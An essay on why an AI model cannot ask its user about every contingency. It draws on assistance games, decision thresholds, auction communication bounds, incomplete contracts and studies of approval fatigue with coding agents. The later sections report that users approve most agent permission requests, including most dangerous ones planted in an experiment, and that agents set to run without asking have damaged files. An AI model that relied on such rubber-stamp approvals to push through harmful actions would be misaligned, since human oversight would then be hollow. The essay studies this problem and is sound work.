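# The limits of asking people about every contingency in a general-purpose AI assistant

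## The idea that an assistant should ask

A general-purpose AI assistant carries out any kind of task for a person, such as booking travel, editing documents or buying groceries. The person usually says what they want in a sentence or two, which leaves most of the details open. When the assistant cannot tell which of those details the person would care about, it can guess or ask. Researchers in human–computer interaction have long argued for asking because a wrong guess wastes the person's time. Researchers in AI safety have argued for it because a capable system that acts on a wrong guess about human aims could do serious harm. But a general-purpose assistant encounters more unusual circumstances than anyone could answer questions about. Research on the limits of asking draws on decision theory, learning theory, and experiments with people and language models.

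### A fruit errand

Suppose a person tells an assistant to buy some fruit for a salad, and the assistant decides on grapes. The shop has seeded and seedless ones, and the person didn't mention seeds. The seeded grapes are cheaper and taste better, but someone would have to remove the seeds.

The seeds are a *contingency*, meaning a circumstance that the request does not mention and that could change what the person wants done. A request is *underspecified* when, even with its context, it leaves open which of several actions the person wants. Every request omits something, but context can fill the gap. The request for grapes is underspecified unless the assistant knows something that settles the choice, such as that the salad is for a toddler's birthday, which makes seedless grapes clearly right. A *query* is one question that the assistant asks the person ("seeded or seedless?"), and answering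 it takes some time and attention. The *default* is whatever the assistant does when it has no answer. It could buy the seedless grapes, or it could come home without grapes, which looks cautious but makes the salad worse.

The same problem arises when the stakes are higher. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a classic AI textbook, gave a driving example in an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll (Carroll, in *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*). A passenger who says "take me to the airport" does not mean "at all costs". If an earthquake has brought down the Bay Bridge, the passenger does not want a 200-mile detour that ends an hour after the flight has left. A human driver understands when to give up on the instruction, even though the passenger never spelled out those conditions and probably never thought of them.

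### Russell's case for machines that are unsure

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, starts from what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers write down a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. This works for Go, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Outside such artificial settings, Russell argues, people have very little chance of stating their objectives completely and correctly, and a more capable machine will pursue the flawed version more effectively. A shopping assistant with the fixed objective of buying fruit at the lowest price would keep buying seeded grapes if they were cheapest, because complaints about the pips would not change its objective.

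Instead, Russell proposes a machine that tries to satisfy the person's preferences but is uncertain what they are. It learns about them from evidence, which for Russell includes choices, commands, requests, permissions, and even inaction.

An assistant has a reason to ask only if it is unsure what the person wants and has some way to reduce that doubt. Russell grants that if the assistant could never learn anything more about this person and seeds, it could weigh the two possibilities by their probabilities, buy whichever kind does better on average, and behave exactly like a machine with a known objective (the average one). He points out that this shortcut fails as soon as the machine can get further evidence about what the person wants, because the best plan may then begin with getting that evidence.

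### The assistance game

The formal version of this idea is the *assistance game*, in which a person and an assistant share one objective that only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a two-player game with identical payoffs. The game has a set of possible states of the world and a set of possible preference parameters, θ. A reward function assigns a number to every combination of state, person's action, assistant's action and θ, and both players receive that number. The person observes θ, but the assistant has only a *prior*, an estimate of how likely each possible θ is before any evidence comes in. Because the reward is shared, the person does better by teaching and the assistant does better by learning, so nobody needs to build in teaching or learning as a separate goal. *A Brief Summary of Research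 on Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017) lists several properties of optimal solutions, including an incentive for the robot to ask questions first.

A toy example in a Future of Life Institute slide deck (2019) shows how information passes between a person and a robot. The person values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents. The robot knows only that the two values add up to a dollar. The person moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Two staples would be the person's best move if the robot's response didn't matter, since they are worth $1.02 and one of each is worth $1.00. But the robot would take two staples as a sign that the person favours staples and would make 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If the person gives up two cents and makes one of each to signal a weak preference, the robot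 infers that the person values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00.

By the same reasoning, a person who sends an assistant out for "fruit" when they could easily have said "seedless grapes" has given it some evidence that they do not much mind which fruit they get. The evidence is weak, since they may not have thought about seeds.

Quanta Magazine reports an example from Russell's work in which a robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for someone. The robot estimates that the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with an average of +10, and doing nothing is worth 0. If it has to choose alone, it should book. If it can consult her first, she will approve the booking when she likes the room and stop it when she does not, which removes the losses and raises the expected value above +10. If every value in the range is equally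 likely, for example, she approves 60% of the time, those bookings are worth 30 on average, and the expected value is 18. Decision theorists call the gain from asking, here 8, the value of information. Russell and his collaborators proved, using what they call the off-switch game, that the robot does better to let her decide unless it is completely certain what she would do. In that game, her "no" amounts to switching the robot off.

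Russell says, however, that a robot solving an assistance game has nonnegative value to people only under certain assumptions about its prior. One of them concerns the prior's support, the set of preferences to which it gives nonzero probability. If the assistant starts by giving zero probability to anyone preferring seeded grapes, ordinary Bayesian updating will never raise it.

### From a reason to ask to a rule for asking

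A simple policy would be for the assistant to ask whenever a case is unusual. This sounds safe, is easy to state, and seems to be what an assistant unsure of itself would do.

In the assistance game, the assistant asks only when asking is the best move for the two players together, given what it already believes and what else it could do, so the game does not imply that it should ask about every contingency. Often it will already believe quite a lot about what the person wants. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell suggests that machines could build a general prior about human preferences from books, including novels, and then refine it for each individual, for example when they learn that someone is vegan. An assistant with a decent prior about fruit salads might be right to buy the seedless grapes without asking.

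An assistant that asks whenever something is unusual will also ask some pointless questions and miss some useful ones. It would ask about a purple carrot, which makes no difference to most soups, but not about seeded grapes, which are ordinary and could spoil a salad. The policy is still worth examining seriously, because it is roughly what people mean when they say that a careful assistant "would just check".

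Much depends on when the checking happens, and there are three possible times.

The assistant can ask before it starts the task. A question like "Do you mind seeds?" takes a moment while the person is still there giving the instruction. But the assistant has to foresee the contingency, and before it gets to the shop it may not know what the shop stocks.

The assistant can ask when the case arises, by sending a message from in front of the shelf. It then knows which contingency it faces and doesn't need to ask about the others. But the person may be in a meeting, and the errand waits until they reply. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, says that systems that carry out limited orders have the advantage of being able to query the user both before and during a task, provided that an ambiguous situation arises and the system recognises it as ambiguous.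 An assistant that doesn't register that seeds might matter will take the first grapes it sees without asking.

Finally, the assistant can act provisionally and then ask. It buys the seedless grapes, keeps the receipt and asks whether they will do. Judging a real bag of grapes is easier than judging a hypothetical one, and a person who is content barely needs to respond. This works when the action is easy to undo, which may not be true of sending an email or deleting a folder.

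### Earlier work on when to ask

The problem of whether to act or ask is older than the assistance game. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, set out twelve principles for software that shares the initiative with its user. Horvitz recommended that a system use dialogue to resolve key uncertainties while "considering the costs of potentially bothering a user needlessly". He also recommended doing less but doing it correctly when uncertainty is high, and leaving results in a form the user can refine.

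His test case was LookOut, a program that read the email on a user's screen and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. The estimate came from a text classifier that its developers had first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or drafted the appointment without asking.

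The choice rests on expected utility. Write $p$ for the probability that the user has the goal, given the evidence. The expected utility of acting is

$$p \cdot u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p) \cdot u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

and doing nothing and asking have matching expressions with their own utilities. Plotted against $p$, each is a straight line, and the best option at any point is the highest line. Asking typically does less damage than an unwanted action and is worth less than simply performing a wanted one, so its line tends to come out on top in the middle. The result is two thresholds: do nothing below the lower one, act above the upper one, ask in between.

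Some invented utilities show how the thresholds behave. Suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants the action and 0 if not, doing nothing is worth 0.2 and 0.9 in the same two cases, and asking is worth 0.8 and 0.6. The program should then ask whenever $p$ is between about 0.33 and 0.75. If the user is busy and a question is worth 0.15 less in both cases, that range shrinks to between 0.50 and about 0.56. If a question is worth 0.2 less, the range disappears, and the program should either act or do nothing. In Horvitz's scheme, a program can therefore be quite uncertain about what the user wants and still never ask.

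LookOut also had a version of asking afterwards. It filled in the appointment and left the user to edit and save it. If the message gave no definite day or time, it opened a suitable week of the calendar and left the rest to the user. This worked for a single service, with one uncertain goal, essentially one question to ask and a few utilities that covered every case. A general-purpose assistant has no such short list of goals, questions and utilities. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024), which Horvitz co-wrote, still lists as open challenges how users can convey what an agent should achieve, which preferences it should respect and what it should do differently next time.

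Arbital discussed the broader problem with much more powerful systems in mind. Its *AI alignment* index summarises the entry *user querying* as a list of standard difficulties, and the first example is prioritising what to query. The entry distinguishes between things that are potentially bad (the system has flagged them), considered bad (the user would object to them) and actually bad. These categories can differ because the user may approve something harmful after failing to follow the explanation, or the system may drift towards harmful options that the user does not recognise as harmful. Prioritising becomes difficult when the system flags very broadly. The entry gives the example of a system for which, 10% of the time, something actually bad falls outside the 1,000 most suspicious items that the user has time to check. In those cases, the user would miss the harm even if they answered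 every question correctly.

In a discussion under the entry on task-directed systems, one participant raised a sharper objection, that a system which needs a human for every medium- or long-term decision would "rapidly become impractical". He proposed that it consult the human only occasionally and otherwise act on its prediction of what the human would have answered. The other main participant doubted that such predictions could cover enough of what people want. He preferred a system that avoids unnecessary side effects and reports the large ones it expects, even if some of those checks turn out to be needless. They did not settle the disagreement, though neither defended asking about everything.

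The simple policy faces three problems that the models above mostly assume away. The first is the number of cases. An assistance game starts from a given set of possible preferences, but no one gives a real assistant a list of what might matter. The second is the attention that questions require, which the hotel calculation leaves out. The third is that preferences change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat θ as static, while Russell wonders whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the person of 2035. Preferences can also change within a day, and someone who was happy to deal with seeds on Sunday may have no patience for them on Monday.

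## Why the possible cases cannot all be asked about in advance

The most thorough approach is to ask every question before the task starts. How long that takes depends on how many cases there are and how much an answer about one case reveals about the others.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose the assistant has a list of 20 yes/no features that could bear on the fruit errand, such as whether the grapes are seeded, whether a toddler is coming, and whether the shop has run out of melon. These features have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. If the assistant described every combination and the person took ten seconds to say what to buy in each case, the interview would last about 121 days without breaks, or a year at eight hours a day. Each additional feature doubles the total, so with 30 features the interview would take about 340 years, even without breaks.

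Nobody would run the interview this way, because it treats each combination as if the other million answers revealed nothing about it. At the opposite extreme, each feature might matter by a fixed amount whatever the others are. If seeds make the fruit worse by the same amount no matter who is coming, one question about seeds covers all 524,288 combinations that include them. The person then has 20 questions to answer, which takes less than three and a half minutes. (These are somewhat harder questions, since the person has to say how much a feature matters and not only what to buy.)

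Most real preferences lie somewhere in between. Seeds matter more when a toddler is coming, so the assistant also has to ask about seeds and toddlers together. There are 190 pairs of features, which brings the total to 210 questions and 35 minutes. In symbols, let $x_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The value of a case, compared with the plain case in which every feature is absent, is then

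$$\sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, x_i x_j$$

and the 210 answers supply the 20 numbers $w_i$ and the 190 numbers $w_{ij}$. Triples can matter too: seeds are a problem when a toddler is coming, unless an adult is going to cut up the grapes anyway. Triples add 1,140 questions, for a total of 1,350 and nearly four hours. If every set of features can have an effect of its own, the count is back to 1,048,575, one fewer than before only because the plain case serves as the zero point.

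So the size of the problem depends on how far a person's preferences break down into separate parts. Practical elicitation methods need few questions because they assume some structure of this kind, as do the learning-theory proofs that limit how many queries a learner needs. But the assumption has to be right. An assistant that treats the choice between seeded and seedless grapes as independent of whether toddlers are coming to the party will finish its 20 questions quickly and still buy the wrong grapes.

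### What economists have proved

Counting questions in this way may seem too pessimistic, because a series of questions that each depend on the previous answers might find the best action without revealing all of the person's preferences. Nisan and Segal (2006) studied a version of this idea in auctions in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*.

Nisan and Segal consider an auctioneer dividing L different items among bidders who care about combinations, as happens in sales of radio spectrum licences. A complete account of one bidder's preferences gives a value for each of the 2^L − 1 bundles that contain at least one item, which is more than a billion values for 30 items. They proved that any procedure guaranteed to find the division with the highest total value must, in the worst case, communicate at least as much as a complete account of one bidder's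 preferences.

The proof pairs each possible first bidder with a second bidder who values every bundle at exactly what the first would lose by giving up that bundle from the full set. Every way of dividing the items between them then has the same total value. Suppose the procedure exchanges the same messages for two such pairs, whose first bidders have different values. It would also exchange those messages if the pairs swapped second bidders, so it would choose the same division for both new pairs. But after the swap the divisions no longer all tie, and no single division is best for both new pairs. The procedure therefore needs different messages for every possible set of first-bidder values.

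Accepting a slightly worse division does not help much. With two bidders, selling everything as one lot to the higher bidder always secures at least half of the best possible total value. To guarantee more than half, a procedure needs a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of items, reaching at least 155 million for 30 items. The problem is not limited to rare cases. For some probability distributions over preferences, a procedure needs exponential communication to do better than the single-lot sale even on average.

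The theorem applies to two or more people who each know only their own values, and it places almost no restrictions on those values. It assumes that everyone answers truthfully, so the difficulty does not come from lying.

One person with one assistant doesn't meet the first condition, and Nisan and Segal set that case aside as trivial. A person who can see what the shop has can name the basket they want, which takes one yes or no for each item. In a survey chapter, Segal describes mechanisms that offer each participant a restricted menu and ask them to confirm that the proposed option is the best on it. With a single participant, this amounts to showing them what the shop has and letting them choose. The theorem therefore gives no reason to doubt that a person can tell an assistant what to buy today.

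The exponential growth returns when the person has to answer before anyone knows what the shop will have. They must then choose a policy that covers every possible state of the shop, which in the simplest version means choosing "buy" or "don't buy" for each of the 1,048,576 combinations. A yes/no answer can at best halve the number of remaining policies, so in the worst case the assistant needs 1,048,576 answers to identify the person's policy. This argument holds even with a single bidder, but it assumes that the person's preferences could follow any pattern, and no real shopper's preferences are that arbitrary.

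The auction theorem comes closer to applying when the assistant has information that the person lacks. If a shop set a separate price for every possible combination of fruit, its price list would correspond to the second bidder. If the shop instead prices each fruit individually, the assistant can send the person 20 prices and wait for a reply.

Nisan and Segal conclude that enormous communication can be avoided only if preferences are known beforehand to belong to some restricted class. It isn't obvious which restrictions are strong enough. If the items are identical, so that bidders care only about how many they get, a good approximation takes very few bits. Exact efficiency also takes a manageable amount of communication if the items are substitutes, which means that a rise in the price of one never makes a bidder want less of another. But under the slightly weaker assumption that each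 extra item adds less value the more a bidder already has, exact efficiency still requires an exponential amount of communication. Even that assumption fails when items complement each other, as when cream is worth more to someone who already has strawberries.

### The qualification problem

All of these counts start from a finished list of features or items. In *Circumscription*, a 1980 paper on common-sense reasoning, the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that everyday actions have no finished list of preconditions, which he called the qualification problem. To cross a river in a rowboat, for example, someone needs oars and rowlocks, and the oars must be unbroken and fit the rowlocks. A rule that tried to include every such condition would be too unwieldy to use, and somebody could still think of another one.

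People manage anyway by assuming things are normal unless they hear otherwise. McCarthy illustrates this in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of the paper named after an old puzzle about getting six people across a river in a boat that seats two. The wording does not rule out a nearby bridge or a helicopter, but a solver who proposes using either has misunderstood the puzzle, because the sensible reading is that there is neither unless the puzzle includes it.

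McCarthy's formal version of this habit, which he named circumscription, is the conjecture that the known facts are all the relevant facts. *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, another section of the paper, explains why ordinary logic cannot express it. In ordinary logic, adding facts never invalidates a conclusion, but it can invalidate one drawn by circumscription. For example, the plan to row across no longer holds when someone notices that the oars are missing. McCarthy adds that a program could carry out such a plan immediately or first look for further facts that might change it, which is much the same choice an assistant has when deciding whether to ask.

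McCarthy was concerned with the conditions under which an action would work, but the conditions under which a person would still want it seem at least as open-ended. The person who asked for fruit doesn't want the grapes if they are mouldy, if a guest has just mentioned an allergy, or if the staff are on strike and the person would never cross a picket line. Even if preferences broke down into independent features, 20 questions would cover only the 20 features on the list. The assistant could end with one more question, "Is there anything else I should know?", but the person would then have to think of the picket line themselves.

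### Why contracts have gaps

Economists and lawyers have studied the same difficulty in agreements between people. Their ideal is a *complete contingent contract*, which specifies what an agent will receive for every action in every state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, note that scholars have recognised for decades that such contracts are routinely impossible to write. For example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't mention hurricanes or rotten peas, but the parties presumably did not intend delivery to be due if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

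Several of the reasons contracts have gaps also apply to a person answering an assistant's questions. The parties fail to think of some circumstances. They could think of others, but working out what to do in each would take more effort than it is worth. Some circumstances are hard to describe without ambiguity. For example, two people could apply the condition "unless the grapes look a bit tired" differently. Sometimes the parties leave a gap they could fill, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate then.

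Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to the reward functions that designers write for AI systems. They argue that errors in these functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", for much the same reasons that contracts have gaps. Their argument counts against trying to ask about everything beforehand, since that amounts to drafting a complete contract by asking questions. Questions can still be useful in general, as one way to repair a flawed reward function.

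Contracts work despite their gaps because people fill the gaps from outside the text. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss an example from earlier work on AI safety in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward covers only boxes. A human worker whose contract also doesn't mention vases walks around it without having to ask her employer. She reads the contract as including an implied term about breaking things, because she knows how courts, employers and her own conscience would judge a smashed vase.

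This solution has its own limits. Perhaps the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients and nobody cares about the vase, or perhaps the vase is sacred to those same patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think writing a community's norms into a machine would be as impossible as writing a complete contract, and they propose that the machine be able to consult those norms as cases arise. They present this as a conjecture and a research agenda. A language model trained on a large amount of human writing probably has more background knowledge of norms than the box-moving robot, but it would still have to work out whose vase it is.

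### Leaving rare cases until they happen

Even when someone could settle a case in advance, it may not be worth the trouble. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) analysed the choice lawmakers face between a rule, whose content they fix before people act, and a standard, whose content a court supplies afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a requirement to drive with reasonable care is a standard. Working out a rule takes effort once, and the rule is then useful each time it applies. That effort is worthwhile for situations that come up constantly, but it is mostly wasted on unusual ones, because most of them never happen.

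The same trade-off applies to questions. Let $c$ be the time it takes to answer a question in advance, $d$ the time it takes to deal with the case if it comes up, and $p$ the probability that it does. Asking in advance saves time on average when $c < p\,d$. Suppose there are 1,000 contingencies, each with a 1% chance of arising this year. Settling them all beforehand, at ten seconds each, takes almost three hours. About ten will arise, and settling those on the spot, at a minute each, takes ten minutes. With these invented figures, a question is worth asking in advance only if the case has more than a one-in-six chance of coming up. Frequent cases pass this test easily, because one early answer can save several interruptions.

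Some rare cases also pass it, because $d$ includes the damage from a wrong guess if the person will be out of reach. Someone who leaves an assistant in charge of a rented flat and goes hiking for a week should probably say what to do about a burst pipe, even though one is unlikely.

### The long tail

Kaplow's argument is less reassuring if unusual cases are common when taken together, as they may be. In many collections of events, a few kinds are common and a very large number turn up only once or twice. These rare kinds, called the *long tail*, can together make up a substantial share of all events.

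An assistant's own records give a way to estimate that share. Statisticians call the total probability of all the kinds not yet seen the *missing mass*. Perhaps the most common way to estimate it, according to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), is the Good–Turing estimator, which dates from 1953 and takes its name from the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing. It says that the chance that the next case will be of a new kind is roughly

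$$\frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{number of cases seen so far}}$$

Suppose an assistant has handled 10,000 requests, and 1,500 kinds of request have come up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next request will be of a kind the assistant has not handled before is 1,500 / 10,000, or 15%.

To see why this works, we can set aside each of the 10,000 requests in turn and check whether its kind appears among the other 9,999. It is missing exactly when that kind occurs once in the whole record. This is true of 1,500 requests, so 15% would have been new given all the others. The next request should be of a new kind about as often.

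New kinds of request can still appear after a long record. If there were only 1,000 kinds, all equally common, then after 10,000 requests the chance that the next one would be of a new kind would be about 1 in 20,000. When the distribution has a long tail, that chance falls much more slowly. For one family of such distributions, it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of requests, so reducing it from 15% after 10,000 requests to 1.5% would take a million requests. Ohannessian and Dahleh (2010) studied when the estimator does better than a formula that ignores the data, and their results explain why it works particularly well for heavy-tailed distributions such as those in natural language. People make their requests to assistants largely in natural language, but that doesn't prove that the things they want have equally long tails.

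The 15% also depends on what counts as a kind. If kinds are as broad as "buying food", the assistant will soon have seen nearly all of them. If a kind includes the shop, the date and the weather, every request is new and the estimate is 100%. The useful grouping puts two cases together when the person would want the same thing done in both, but the assistant doesn't know that grouping at the start.

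The estimate also assumes that cases arrive independently and from a distribution that doesn't change. Driverless cars show how both assumptions can fail. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo's robotaxis have kept running into situations they have no prepared response for as the company has expanded to 15 US cities. A record from one city is therefore only a partial guide to the next.

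A clearer example of rare cases not being independent came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had foreseen this, and its cars treated a dark signal as a four-way stop by default. They could also ask a human to confirm. Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some of the delays added to the congestion. Requests about an occasional broken light make little work, but that day a large part of the fleet met the same rare case within hours.

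CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections awaiting human commands. The company had about 70 people available at any time to help its entire global fleet. CBS News also says that the cars lost contact when the mobile network failed, so a shortage of helpers may not fully explain the stoppages. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively, which presumably means asking less. The cars were asking paid staff about safe driving, not asking passengers what they wanted, but a household assistant could also have many questions at once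 if a storm cancelled a flight, closed a school and emptied the shops on one afternoon.

### Most unusual cases do not matter

One objection is that most of these cases make no difference to what the person wants. For example, a carrot may be purple, the shop may have moved its fruit to another aisle, or the cashier may be new. If 99% of unusual cases call for the ordinary action, the enormous counts are a poor guide to how often an assistant will go wrong.

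Exhaustive asking would spend nearly all of the person's time on trivial cases, which is a good reason to give it up. But knowing that most cases are trivial doesn't tell the assistant which cases are in the remaining 1%. Suppose exactly one of the 1,048,576 combinations calls for something different, and nothing about the others hints at which one it is. Checking them one at a time would take about 524,000 questions on average. If all combinations are equally likely, an assistant that skipped the search would go wrong less than once in a million errands on average. That risk is well worth taking if the mistake leaves seeds in a salad, but much harder to justify if it puts a child in hospital.

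There are usually hints that an unfamiliar request needs a different action, and the assistant can use them to decide when to ask. Suppose a person makes 20 requests a day, or 7,300 a year, and 15% of them, or 1,095, are of a new kind, with that share holding steady all year. Suppose also that one in 50 of these, about 22, needs a different action. An assistant that asked about every unfamiliar request would interrupt three times a day to catch 22 problems a year. With a filter that flags 90% of the cases that matter and 10% of those that don't, it would ask about 127 questions a year, roughly one every three days, and miss about two problems. These rates are invented, but they show how much the number of questions depends on the filter. A stricter filter would reduce that number further but miss more problems.

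A filter based only on rarity would miss the seeded grapes, so it must also account for what could go wrong and how badly. Much of the knowledge needed to judge this is general, even when the answer to the question is private. An assistant can learn from ordinary reading that nuts are dangerous to some children without knowing anything about the children at this party. It then has good reason to ask about allergies before adding walnuts to the salad, but no reason to ask about the colour of the carrots.

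## What questions cost the person who answers

Carrying out even twenty requests a day involves many small decisions, such as which shop to try and whether to pay for delivery. Suppose an assistant makes 2,000 of these decisions a day, 5% of them involve something unusual, and it asks about every unusual one. The person then gets 100 questions a day and, at 20 seconds an answer, spends about 33 minutes on them. Someone who runs ten such assistants gets 1,000 questions and spends about 5.6 hours answering, most of a working day.

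The 20 seconds is a guess, and it may be too high for simple questions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Those who had to allow or deny each of its 18 actions spent a total of 142 seconds doing so, or about eight seconds per action. At that rate, ten assistants would take up 2.2 hours a day. But "allow" or "deny" is about the easiest answer to give, and the participants had no other work to return to.

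Someone else could answer some of the questions. An older IEEE Spectrum article, *We Need Robots That Are Smart Enough to Ask for Help*, suggested that robots could send their questions to paid strangers, though it noted that people might not want strangers looking around their homes. Strangers can also answer only general questions, such as whether a shirt belongs in the washing machine, and not questions about a particular person's preferences, such as whether they mind seeds.

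### Interruption and delay

The budget above leaves out the cost of being interrupted. Over a 16-hour day, 100 questions arrive about every ten minutes, and 1,000 arrive about every 58 seconds. If the person needs an extra minute each time to get back to what they were doing, the 100 questions take up 133 minutes instead of 33. (The minute is invented. It would be shorter for someone washing up and longer for someone drafting a contract.)

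Many software developers already face this problem because they use *coding agents*, assistants that write code and run commands on the developer's computer. *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports on 14 developers who regularly run several agents at once and have to coordinate them, monitor them, and recover context after interruptions. One developer interviewed by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the point of being faster. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Most said that agents had reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding. These findings show how the work feels, but not how many minutes developers lose to each interruption.

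An assistant can interrupt less by saving its questions for lunchtime. The person then loses their place once instead of many times, but a question that came up at nine waits for hours, and the errand may wait too. The delay probably won't matter if the question is about next month's holiday, but a late answer about grapes could mean a salad without fruit. Delays can also affect other people, as when the robotaxis' confirmation requests piled up in San Francisco and the waiting cars added to the traffic.

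### Approving without reading

People who are asked many questions may also stop reading them. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents that ask permission before running a command or changing a file. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, uses the term *approval fatigue* for when people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

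Many users admit that they don't read permission requests carefully. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that 3 of 16 people read such requests carefully and that 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make them go away.

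Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in actual use, users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

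The number of requests seems to matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because more than four in five testers missed the dangerous command even early on. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with real files to lose. Anthropic also published the result in support of its own product, an automated reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. I expect the percentages to differ elsewhere, but the testers would have to be very unusual for the basic problem to disappear.

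Being careful in general doesn't seem to stop developers from approving actions without close review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote still often approved at least one type of action this way. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users both hear about more incidents and see more requests.

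Some evidence suggests that experienced users shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets these results as such a shift, which seems plausible, though the data cover one product that people use mostly for software, and those who stay for 750 sessions may have been different from the start.

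People also respond differently to different kinds of questions. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A plan describes choices that the person probably has opinions about, while a command may tell them very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a setup script, where approval covers whatever code the script contains. "Seeded or seedless?" is more like a plan, and people can't answer it by pressing "allow". The figures on permission requests may therefore exaggerate how carelessly people would answer questions about their own tastes, although someone in a hurry can still pick the first option.

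### When a careless answer is worse than none

In the hotel example, asking helped because the person approved the booking only when she liked the room. If people approve almost everything, asking can do harm.

Suppose an action has a 10% chance of being harmful. It is worth 1 if it is fine and −20 if it is harmful, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting without asking is worth −1.1 on average, so an assistant that gets no answer should do nothing. If it asks someone who spots every harmful action, the expected value rises to 0.9. Now suppose the person catches only 13.6% of harmful actions, like the testers, and approves all the harmless ones. If the assistant does as it is told, the expected value is

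$$0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 0.864 \times 20 \approx -0.83$$

which is worse than doing nothing, even before counting the person's time. With these numbers, asking beats doing nothing only if the person catches more than 55% of the harmful actions.

An assistant that knew how carelessly this person answers would lower its estimate of the probability of harm only slightly after a "yes", from 10% to about 8.8%, and should still do nothing. But permission systems normally treat approval as permission, whether or not the person read the request.

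Careless approvals do contribute to real failures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, because the alternative was answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

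A careless answer can also affect later decisions. Someone who presses "Always Allow" to get rid of one request may have approved many future actions. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, since they may reflect fatigue. Otherwise, an assistant that learns from answers would mistake a tired person's approval for a real preference.

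Yan's experiment gives little support for the idea that people become careful again as soon as they get fewer questions. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them. When the assistant asked to do something outside the assigned task, this group approved 67% of the requests, compared with 40% among people who had to decide on every action. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because people in the first group saw only the requests that their own rules left for them to decide. Some approvals may also have been sincere, since a person may be glad to have the assistant call the airport even though they never asked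 it to.

### Searching the records before asking

An assistant can avoid some questions by finding the answer itself. For example, old receipts may show that the person always buys seedless grapes. But if ten assistants found the answers to half of their combined 1,000 questions in records, the person would still spend about 2.8 hours answering the rest, and the assistants would have spent time searching.

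Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, analyse this trade-off mathematically. In their example, a purchasing manager has several agents, each handling a different purchase. Each agent is missing one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, which may or may not appear in the records of earlier orders. In each period, an agent can either search the records once or do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing requirement. It can also send the manager a question. The manager is available in each period with probability $a$ and can answer at most one question per period. While an agent waits, it can keep working or searching, and it withdraws its question if it finds the answer first.

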